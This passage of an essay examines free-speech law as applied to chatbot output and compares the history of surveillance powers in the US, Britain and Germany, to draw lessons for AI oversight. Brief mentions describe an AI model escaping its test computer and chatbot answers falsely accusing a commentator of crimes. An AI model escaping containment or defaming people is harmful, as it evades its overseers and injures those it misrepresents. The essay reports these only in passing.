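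A chatbot user would find this even harder, because someone who gets a cautious answer cannot tell whether an official asked for it. The developer would know, but it may not want to sue an official whose approval it needs.

### Whose speech is it?

These protections cover AI only as far as the First Amendment does, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model's answers. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that it does not. He thinks effective AI safety laws must limit what models can output, so it matters whether those limits restrict anyone's speech. In his view they don't, because nobody with free-speech rights communicates anything when a model produces text. The model has no such rights, the developer built a system that can produce almost any sentence and does not know or intend the particular one a user sees, and the user did not write the answer.

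Other scholars reach the same conclusion for different reasons. According to a survey in Lawfare, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy stress that no human speaker knows what a model will output as it generates text. According to another Lawfare article, Dan Burk compares a model's output to a pattern in the clouds, in which people see a meaning that nobody put there.

One reply is that developers put some of the meaning into a model's answers. The article that discusses Burk compares an AI company to a newspaper publisher, who does not write every story but hires the reporters and sets the editorial direction. A developer does something similar when it selects training data and rewards some answers over others. This argument is strong when a company has deliberately shaped an answer, for example by training its model to present both sides of the abortion debate, and weaker when the company did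 not expect the answer.

In an article whose introduction appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson are inclined to protect AI output partly because of its creators' rights, but probably more because of users' rights to listen and to speak. The Supreme Court relied on recipients' rights in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Court did not ask whether the foreign governments sending the mail had any rights.

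The consequences of Salib's position also count against it. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that without First Amendment protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that protecting AI speech is better than letting the government decide a model's answers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a similar warning that officials could require chatbots to recognise only two genders.

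People on Salib's side also worry that if every output were protected speech, companies could use the First Amendment to attack privacy and consumer protection laws as well as safety rules. But protection would not prevent all regulation, since the government can already punish fraud, defamation and threats, which consist entirely of words. The users' argument is therefore more convincing than Salib's, because it would still allow a rule against nerve-agent recipes. Salib's position, taken alone, would remove an important defence against a rule about the president.

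One compromise is to protect AI output only while humans contribute enough to it. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) proposes that courts consider how much of the training data came from people and how much users' prompts shape the output. He thinks current chatbots pass this test. But developers increasingly train models on text that other models generated, so a chatbot's criticism of the government could lose protection because its training data changed, even if its words stayed the same.

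### The first court rulings

The best-known ruling came in a lawsuit against Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in Florida after months of conversations with the chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, as a beer seller was once allowed to defend its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are expressive. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered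 whether a company makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI system.

Judge Conway left open whether AI output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, though people sometimes cite the case as a ruling that it is not. The parties settled, and she confirmed the dismissal in January 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. As a result, no appeals court will review her reasoning.

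Defamation cases offer only indirect support for treating chatbot output as speech. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts Conway's ruling with one from a Georgia state court, which suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the conservative commentator Robby Starbuck sue Google over AI answers that falsely accused him of rape, assault and other crimes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that at this stage Delaware requires only that a plaintiff's claims be conceivable. Starbuck's evidence included AI output stating that 2,843,917 users had seen the falsehoods. Google called that output unreliable.

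Adams treated the answers as statements that Google had published to other people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody communicates when a chatbot answers. But a court can hold a company responsible for false statements without deciding whether the Constitution protects its true ones.

More rulings are likely. The widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, reports that in October she asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

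### What a system does and what it says

A judge can avoid much of the debate about AI speech by asking whether the harm came from words or from something else. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* explains the distinction with a 1991 Ninth Circuit case. Two people ate poisonous mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had described as safe, and both needed liver transplants. The court ruled that they could not sue the publisher as the maker of a defective product, because the defect was in the book's ideas. They could have brought that claim if a defect in the physical book had injured them.

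An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers is like a book with an exploding binding. A rule against such break-ins does not depend on any message, so courts should apply at most intermediate scrutiny. A chatbot that gives bad advice about mushrooms is closer to a book that gives the same advice. FIRE fears that broad liability for such advice would lead developers to block whole subjects, since they cannot check every answer in advance the way a newspaper editor checks articles. It cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

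Conway used a version of this distinction. She allowed claims about the design of the Character.AI app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not claims that its ideas were a defective product. In June 2026 a California judge took a similar approach when she upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes the judge's finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design caused harm, regardless of its content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

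Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot than in a social network. Instagram could remove endless scrolling without changing a single post, but a developer who makes a chatbot less flattering changes what it says. The same difficulty arises with a Minnesota law that prohibits companies from letting users turn a photograph of a real person into a realistic nude. The law restricts what a tool does, but officials can recognise a violation only by looking at the resulting picture.

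xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. A trial judge refused to block the law because the company had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, as CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports. The order is good news for xAI, but other courts can learn very little from it about the First Amendment.

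Instructions for a biological weapon are a harder case still, because the words themselves are dangerous. A government could reasonably argue that such instructions work more like a tool than an opinion, as the Second Circuit said of DeCSS, or it could accept strict scrutiny and try to satisfy it. In 2010 the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a law against giving terrorist groups training or expert advice, and upheld it even for people who wanted to teach peaceful methods. The justices deferred to the government on national security, and the government's case is stronger for a weapon that could kill thousands.

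Such deference can also help a government with mixed motives. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data and from secretly manipulating what they watched. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and found the concern about data sufficient by itself. An official who disliked a model's politics could similarly defend restricting the model by citing its hacking ability, if that ability was real.

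In June 2025, the Court also upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Adults have a right to see the material, but the Court treated the burden on them as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. States that want age checks for chatbots will probably cite this case. It is a weaker precedent for a chatbot that mostly answers questions about homework and illness, because children also have a right to read about those subjects.

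### Making companies disclose facts

A law that forces a company to publish something also affects speech, because the First Amendment protects a right to stay silent. But judges give the government more freedom to compel such disclosures than to suppress speech. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertisements, the government may generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Such disclosures inform customers and leave the business free to say whatever else it likes.

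California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. xAI challenged the law under the First Amendment, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). But a commentary by LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, notes his warning that xAI could still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

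Appeal judges heard the case on November 18 and seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They referred to recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

In 2024 the same court ruled that California probably could not make social-media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the answers would reveal their opinions on political controversies. Requiring a company to report facts, such as a model's escape from its test computer or the number of computing operations used in training, is therefore fairly safe legally. A company could make a stronger case against a rule requiring it to rate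 its model's political bias. SB 53 is mostly safe. The safety plans it requires contain judgements about risk, but companies write the plans themselves and the law does not prescribe their conclusions.

### The European test

In Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas", so a user can claim a right to a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot has no rights of its own. The same article allows governments to restrict expression for listed purposes, including national security, public safety and the protection of health. It also allows states to license broadcasters and cinemas.

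The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a restriction has a clear basis in law, pursues one of the permitted aims, and is "necessary in a democratic society", which means it must respond to a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim. Courts often test proportionality by asking whether the restriction serves its aim, whether a milder one would work, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to rights. The EU's own courts apply a similar test. American judges also look for milder alternatives, but they first put the rule in a category that largely determines how strictly they review it. European judges leave more of the weighing to the end, and they often allow national governments some discretion.

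The test can restrain governments in much the same way as American law. In 1986 British courts stopped two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoirs. The European Court ruled in 1991 that the orders were justified only until the book was published in the United States in July 1987, because its contents were then no longer secret. American officials had dropped their case against *The Progressive* for much the same reason.

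But the European test also permits restrictions that would be very hard to defend in the United States. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned the Russian state channel RT from broadcasting in its member states. An EU court upheld the ban as a proportionate response to war propaganda. An American judge would apply strict scrutiny to an order that silenced a news channel for its coverage of a war.

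### One AI rule under both systems

Suppose a legislature bans companies from offering a frontier model that gives step-by-step help in making a virus spread more easily between people. Like SB 53, the law exempts information that anyone can readily find elsewhere.

An American judge who agreed with Salib that the answers are not speech would probably uphold the law easily. A judge who thought they were speech would have to decide whether the law targets their content or their function, and might well apply strict scrutiny. Preventing a pandemic is clearly a compelling interest, so the developer's best argument would be that the law blocks more than it needs to. Suppose the required filters stop 20 dangerous requests a week but also 200,000 harmless ones, mostly from students and scientists. If an exception for verified laboratories would reduce the harmless requests blocked to 50,000 without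 letting any dangerous ones through, the judge could ask why the legislature had not included it. A law with that exception would have a good chance of surviving. If the law also required a permit before release, the developer could demand something like *Freedman*'s deadlines and court review.

A European judge could decide the case without settling whether the model's output is speech. The law interferes with users' access to information, but its prohibitions are clear and it serves public safety and health. The exception for laboratories would matter here too, as a less restrictive way to reach the same aim. The judge would then ask whether blocking those 20 requests justifies the remaining 50,000 refusals. It probably does if even one of the 20 could lead to an epidemic, but probably not if all 20 came from people with no chance of obtaining a virus.

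Suppose the legislature adds a clause prohibiting answers that "undermine confidence in vaccination". If American courts treat the answers as speech, they would almost certainly strike down the clause because it takes a side in a public debate. Limiting it to false answers might not save it. In the 2012 case of a man who falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects some deliberate lies.

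In Europe the broad clause would probably also fail, because it is vague and covers accurate reports of side effects. But a court could uphold a ban on specific false claims about a vaccine if the ban lasted only as long as the epidemic and the government showed that the claims were causing deaths. The court would then rely heavily on health officials to say which claims were false.

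## What did surveillance and counter-terrorism powers do to civil liberties?

AI safety laws are too new to show how officials would use them over decades, but powers against spies and terrorists have a long record. Inquiries, lawsuits and leaks have revealed in detail how the United States, Britain and Germany used theirs. Officials repeatedly turned these powers on people who had nothing to do with the original danger, and one of the most intrusive programmes caught almost nobody. Some checks changed what agencies did, though often not the ones legislators had relied on.

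### How the powers reached new targets

The best-known American abuses began with a real danger. The Soviet Union recruited spies through the American Communist Party, and in the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt asked the FBI to watch for "subversive activities", a term nobody defined. A Senate committee led by Frank Church reported in 1976 that the FBI had gone on to open more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. It had investigated the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, for over 25 years to see whether Communists had influence there, although an early report had found that the organisation tended to avoid them.

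The FBI also tried to damage the people it watched. Between 1956 and 1971 it ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme that began with the Communist Party and spread to civil rights leaders, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. In 1964 they mailed Martin Luther King a tape of recordings they had made in his hotel rooms, with a letter he understood as urging him to kill himself. Presidents of both parties asked the FBI for information about their critics, so the abuse served elected politicians as well as the FBI's director.

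In Britain, officials could often reach new targets without stretching the law. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies, covered ordinary crime as well as terrorism, and ministers had allowed local councils to use it. In 2008 Poole Borough Council used it to follow Jenny Paton, her partner and their children for about three weeks because it suspected that they did not live in the catchment area of the school they had applied to. They did live there, and a tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful. Newspapers nevertheless described the case as the abuse of an anti-terrorism law. Since 2012 councils have needed a magistrate's approval, and they can generally use covert surveillance only for offences that carry at least six months in prison.

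In October 2008, the British Treasury used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank that nobody suspected of terrorism. The bank had collapsed, and about 300,000 British savers could not withdraw money from its online accounts. The Treasury had a respectable reason to act, because it feared that the money would leave for Iceland, and the Act allowed a freeze to prevent harm to the British economy. For a time, though, the Treasury's website listed Landsbanki alongside al-Qaeda. The Treasury lifted the order the following June. Parliament had passed the Act three months after the September 11 attacks, and few members had thought then about its use against a failed bank.

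Stop and search affected far more people. Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let the police search anyone in a designated area for articles connected with terrorism, without suspecting them of anything. A senior officer designated the area and a minister confirmed it. The Metropolitan Police kept all of London designated for years by renewing the order every 28 days. In September 2003 officers used the power to search Kevin Gillan, a student on his way to protest at an arms fair, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist there to film the protest.

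In the year to March 2010, police in Great Britain carried out 101,248 searches under section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 and arrested 506 people, none for terrorism. Arrest figures can't show whether the searches deterred anyone from carrying a bomb, but the police's later behaviour suggests they could manage without the power. In January 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Gillan and Quinton v. United Kingdom* that section 44 violated the right to private life, because officers could search people on a hunch and courts had almost no basis for reviewing their decisions. The government soon suspended such searches and later replaced section 44 with a power that requires a senior officer to reasonably suspect a coming attack. Police in Great Britain did not use the new power until 2017, after a bomb exploded on a London Underground train.

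Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a current American example, has expanded mainly through votes in Congress. It dates from 2008 and lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. In 2024, Congress added international drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies may collect intelligence. The 2024 law also let the government demand help from "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations, according to congressional testimony by Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme.

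There is also evidence that section 702 has not become an ordinary crime-fighting tool. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the FBI opened no criminal investigations of Americans outside national security because of section 702 information in any of the last three years. The government compiled that figure itself, but the figure is specific enough for an inspector to check.

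### What the powers achieved

The telephone records programme probably intruded on more people than any other American surveillance or counter-terrorism power. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after September 11, let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 a secret court accepted that the records of nearly every phone call in the country could be relevant, because some would turn out to matter. Phone companies then gave the NSA daily lists of who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

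An analyst could start with a suspicious phone number and look up its contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If each person had called 100 others, one number would lead to 100 people, then 10,000, then a million. The public learned about the programme in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists. The NSA's director then claimed that its surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots, but later conceded that only one or two had depended on the domestic phone records.

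The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members could read the classified files, reported on the NSA's bulk phone records programme in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

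Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the NSA request records from the phone companies instead. This narrower programme cost about $100 million over four years. According to the board's later review, the programme produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA shut it down in 2019.

The board reached a much more favourable conclusion about section 702. In July 2014 it reported about 30 cases in which the programme had first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot, and well over 100 terrorism arrests in cases where it had contributed. The difference makes sense because under section 702 an analyst chooses a foreign target and reads what that person writes, while the phone programme gathered everyone's records in case a pattern emerged. The board relied partly on cases the agencies had picked, but its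 endorsement is more credible because it had rejected the phone programme on the same kind of evidence a few months earlier.

Officials now say that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That figure shows how heavily the agencies use the programme, but not how much intelligence they would miss without it.

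### The American court, auditors and oversight board

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing section 702 targets and for storing and searching their messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only from the government, approves the rules for up to a year or orders changes. Analysts, rather than the court, then choose the targets. They chose about 350,000 in 2025, and companies handed over those people's messages, including any exchanged with Americans. The FBI receives the messages of about 3% of targets, and its staff can search them for an American's name or email address without a warrant. The Justice Department reviews the searches afterwards and reports violations to the court and Congress.

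The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does sometimes refuse government requests. In February 2025 it rejected the government's first application to use section 702 against drug trafficking because two agencies' rules did not protect Americans well enough, and it approved a corrected version in April. But it had also approved the bulk collection of phone records for seven years before the public heard of it, with no opposing lawyer to argue that the requirement for records to be "relevant" ruled out collecting them all.

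Its rules also did not stop widespread misuse. Court opinions declassified in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches in the preceding years, including searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. FBI staff also searched for people involved in the 2020 George Floyd protests, defendants from the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and a member of the House Intelligence Committee, according to Recorded Future News' *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans' data last year* (2026).

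The number of searches then fell sharply. The counts run from December to November and include each distinct name, number or address once, however often the FBI searched for it.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data included by default for most of the year |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Staff had to choose to include it |
| 2023 | 57,094 | From September, lawyers had to approve every batch of searches |
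| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, a new law required prior approval for nearly all searches |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The same |

The 2021 figure makes the improvement look larger than it was. The Dayton Daily News reported that about 1.9 million of that year's searches came from one investigation, in which analysts looked for possible victims of attempted attacks on critical infrastructure. Excluding those searches, the number still fell by almost 90% the following year.

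Much of the improvement came from a change to a computer setting. Previously, any search an FBI employee ran in the agency's databases automatically included the section 702 data. The Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate* says that staff now have to opt in, and that this change and the other reforms nearly eliminated unintended searches. The fall in the number of searches matters more than the 98% in the title. If 2% of searches had broken the rules in both years, violations would have fallen from about 59,000 in 2021 to 150 in 2025.

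The 2024 law let either a supervisor or a lawyer approve a search, but the FBI initially allowed only lawyers to do so. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) links that decision to better compliance. The FBI had considered letting supervisors approve some searches, but told the inspector general that it would not do so for now. Because the review covered only one year, the inspector general would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

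Surveillance under section 702 kept growing in the meantime. According to ODNI, there were 30% more foreign targets in 2025 than in 2023. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used or approved 7,724 search terms for Americans, about twice as many as two years earlier. The reforms changed how the FBI searched the data but did not reduce how much the agencies collected.

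Even the FBI's low counts may be incomplete. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to tools that let analysts narrow a larger set of results to one American's messages without the approvals and records that a search requires. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) cites press reports that the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools and that the Justice Department appealed. The government missed a September 13 legal deadline to publish the ruling or a summary. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that nobody could audit these searches or include them in the yearly counts because the agencies had not logged them as searches. Without the ruling, outsiders cannot tell whether there were a few dozen such searches or many thousands.

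Reformers want a judge to approve a search for an American's messages. Defenders reply in CSIS's *Section 702* that the government may read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax return from the tax authority without a warrant. The analogy is weak, because taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government. An American who emails a cousin abroad does not know that the cousin is a target, and no judge has considered whether the government may read the American's side of the conversation. Defenders' argument about speed is better, since a warrant could slow down a search for the victims of a hacking attack, but Congress could exempt such searches. In April 2024 a House proposal to require warrants failed on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

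Three of the oversight board's five members had recommended court approval in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left one member, too few to conduct formal business. A judge ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The board still published a report in September, which concluded that agencies had updated their privacy rules. But its power had depended on the president leaving his critics in office, and it could no longer produce anything with the authority of its 2014 findings, which Republican and Democratic members had debated and voted on.

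### A minister and a judge in Britain

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires both a minister and a senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, to approve the most intrusive surveillance. When an intelligence agency asks for a warrant, the minister decides whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and the judge then reviews that decision. In an emergency, the agency can start with the minister's approval alone, but the judge must review the warrant within three working days. A single bulk warrant can still cover the communications of a vast number of people.

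The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office includes these judges, also inspects the agencies and publishes a yearly report that includes their errors. Some are simple but have serious results, such as a wrong internet address that sends the police to an innocent family's home. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to a special tribunal without first proving that it happened. Challenging surveillance in court is much harder in the United States. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to section 702 by lawyers and journalists because they could not show that the government had collected their messages, although only the government knew whether it had.

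Requiring a second person to approve a warrant in advance adds little protection if both approvers rely on the same false assurance. This weakness became clear in 2019, when court documents revealed that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had stored data unlawfully for years. Judges had approved its warrants on the understanding that it was following the rules for keeping and deleting data. Staff had known of the problem long before MI5 told the commissioner. The tribunal ruled in 2023 that the failures went back to 2014, and faulted the Home Office for not investigating the warning signs.

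The 2016 Act was largely a response to court cases and leaks, and it gave a public legal basis to much of what the agencies were already doing. They had secretly collected communications records in bulk since the late 1990s under a vague telecommunications law. The tribunal found that this was unlawful until the government acknowledged it in 2015. The agencies could then continue, because disclosure and stricter rules had made the collection lawful.

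After the bombings in Madrid and London, a 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down because it covered practically the whole population and did not adequately limit who could use the records. Britain passed an emergency law within about three months to keep its own retention rules. In a 2016 case about that law, the court again ruled against general retention, though it has since allowed exceptions, including for serious threats to national security.

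Civil liberties groups won a narrower victory in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case that began with Snowden's documents. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that democracies may intercept communications in bulk, but required safeguards at every stage. It found that Britain's system, which had been replaced before the judgment, fell short partly because ministers rather than an independent body approved the warrants, and because it protected journalists' sources too weakly.

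### Germany's control council

In Germany, a constitutional ruling led to a new body that can stop foreign surveillance before it starts. Snowden's documents had prompted a parliamentary inquiry into the BND, the foreign intelligence service, and a 2016 law regulating its interception of foreigners' communications. Foreign journalists and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders challenged the law. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany's constitution protects the privacy of communications even for foreigners abroad. The court allowed bulk interception but required clearer limits, better protection for journalists and lawyers, and independent review with court-like powers.

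Parliament created the Independent Control Council, which started work in 2022. Six experienced federal judges review the legality of the BND's main surveillance measures, normally before the BND carries them out. A separate group of inspectors at the council checks what happens to the data afterwards. The judges serve for 12 years and cannot be reappointed, so they have less reason to please the government in power.

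This design protects foreigners more than the proposed American warrant would, since that warrant would cover only searches for Americans. However, the council has a much shorter record, and outsiders have nothing like the FBI's yearly counts to help them judge its effect.

| | United States, section 702 | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A secret court approves yearly rules, and analysts choose the targets | A minister and a judge approve each warrant | Judges on the council approve the main foreign surveillance measures |
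| Later inspection | Justice Department, inspector general and a depleted oversight board | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The council's inspectors |
| Public evidence | Yearly counts and some court opinions | Yearly reports on warrants and errors | Little operational detail |
| Challenge by an individual | Often fails without proof of surveillance | Tribunal complaint without such proof | Constitutional complaint |
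| Known weakness | Improper and unlogged searches | Judges relied on MI5's assurances | Too short a record to judge |

### Renewal dates and the lapse of 2026

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Legislatures usually do renew it, although supporters of these clauses hope that lawmakers will judge the power on its results once the emergency has passed. Parliament passed Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in about two days in 1974, after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The act stayed in force, through repeated renewals and new versions, until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. The Patriot Act gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

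Section 215 was one of the provisions that stayed temporary. Congress extended it about nine times, counting stopgaps of a few weeks. For years, most members voted without knowing that the government used it to collect nearly everyone's phone records, or without being free to say so in public. It lapsed in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, and President Trump, angry about the FBI's earlier surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto.

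The government still had access to business records after the lapse. The FBI could continue using section 215 in investigations that had begun earlier, and a narrower, pre-2001 version of the power came back into force. ODNI counted 268,369 unique identifiers, such as account names or phone numbers, in information agencies collected under business-records orders in 2025.

Section 702 followed a similar course in 2026. It was due to expire on April 20. Republican opponents defeated renewals of five years and 18 months, and on April 17 Congress passed a ten-day extension. On April 29 the House approved a three-year renewal with tighter rules for FBI searches, but Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, which the Senate would not accept. The next day Congress passed a second extension of 45 days, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap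 plan* (2026) reports. On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's renewal. On June 11 a last attempt at a short extension failed in the House by 218 votes to 198, because Democrats would not support it while Bill Pulte, the head of a housing agency, was Trump's choice for acting head of the intelligence agencies.

The law expired the next day, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and companies must keep obeying them. The court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. In November, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to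 Renew Section 702?* (2026). He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies stopped cooperating.

By November 18 Congress had not decided whether to add a renewal to the annual defence bill. Opponents said this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) expects the new Democratic majority to reform the programme, which would give supporters of renewal a reason to hurry. Trump also demanded that Congress pass his elections bill with any renewal.

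None of the final votes was solely a judgment on whether section 702 worked or needed a warrant rule, but the expiry dates still gave lawmakers some influence. The FBI was making its biggest reforms while it needed votes for a renewal, and in 2024 Congress wrote many of them into law. A sunset clause therefore seems to work more as a regular occasion for bargaining over powers than as a way of ending bad ones. Its value depends on whether lawmakers know enough about the power to bargain well, which is why the missing court ruling matters so much.

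### Which checks changed behaviour

The reforms with the clearest effect made powers harder to misuse at the moment an official wanted to use them. The FBI cut its searches for Americans' data by orders of magnitude by introducing an opt-in setting and approval by its lawyers. After the *Gillan* judgment, British police lost a power to search people without suspicion and hardly used its stricter replacement. The oversight board's 2014 report helped to end the bulk collection of phone records because it tested the government's claim that the program worked against the classified record, and because a 2015 expiry date forced Congress to respond.

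Other checks, including much of Britain's 2016 Act and the government's responses to *Digital Rights Ireland*, mainly gave existing surveillance a better legal basis. Germany's new law went further by creating enforceable protections for foreign journalists, but it also left bulk interception in place. A clear legal basis still has some value, because citizens can argue about a published rule and judges can enforce it. Neither was possible when British agencies relied on a secret reading of an old telecommunications law.

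Much of the exposure and reform of these programs depended on people breaking secrecy rules. Burglars stole the first COINTELPRO documents from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and sent them to newspapers. Snowden's documents led to the end of bulk collection of phone records, the *Big Brother Watch* case and, less directly, the German ruling. The public knows about the disputed search filters because journalists found out about a classified court opinion. Leaks are an unreliable safeguard because they require someone willing to risk prison, and they can also expose legitimate operations.

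People didn't need a leaker to tell them about measures they could see. Gillan and Quinton knew that the police had searched them, and Landsbanki knew that the Treasury had frozen its assets. Internal auditors also found many of the FBI's improper searches, although the public learned about them only after the government declassified the court's opinions.

### How far the record applies to AI

Intelligence agencies monitor people without their knowledge, whereas most AI oversight concerns a few companies that know which official has asked them for what. A frontier developer can hire lawyers, sue and lobby, as software companies did over encryption export controls in the 1990s. The bank freeze is a better comparison for this kind of oversight than section 702, because it shows how officials can apply a broadly worded emergency power to a company that the law's drafters never had in mind.

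The surveillance record is much more relevant when AI rules reach users. If a company flags someone's chatbot conversation and passes it to the police, that person may never find out, just as Americans cannot tell whether the FBI has searched for their emails. A government that could search a shared database of flagged users would face the same temptation the FBI did, and an audit could miss unlogged searches.

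An AI company that knows about government pressure may keep quiet about it. Phone companies knowingly handed over their customers' records for years, and none of them told the customers.

The examples may also make security powers look worse than they are, because inquiries examine scandals rather than uneventful searches. But all three countries have independent courts, a free press and competitive elections, and abuses still continued for years before these caught them. In a country without those institutions, the same powers would probably do more damage, and much less of it would become public.

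## Which safeguards could keep AI oversight from being misused?

The FBI searched for Americans' data far less often once its staff had to opt in to including it and, later, to get approval before most searches. That experience suggests checking officials before they act as well as inspecting their work afterwards. For AI, people have proposed narrowing the range of dangers that officials may act on, setting the steps they must follow, dividing their powers between agencies and moving some of the work out of government. A determined president could probably get round any one of these safeguards, but each makes a particular abuse harder to carry out or hide.

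### A short list of dangers

An official can't easily call criticism a safety hazard if the law lists the hazards and sets a minimum amount of harm, as California's SB 53 does. Amodei would limit the power to block a model to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The fourth is the loosest, because a model that is good at general research could also speed up weapons research. Congress could tighten it by requiring a test showing that the model sped up dangerous work.

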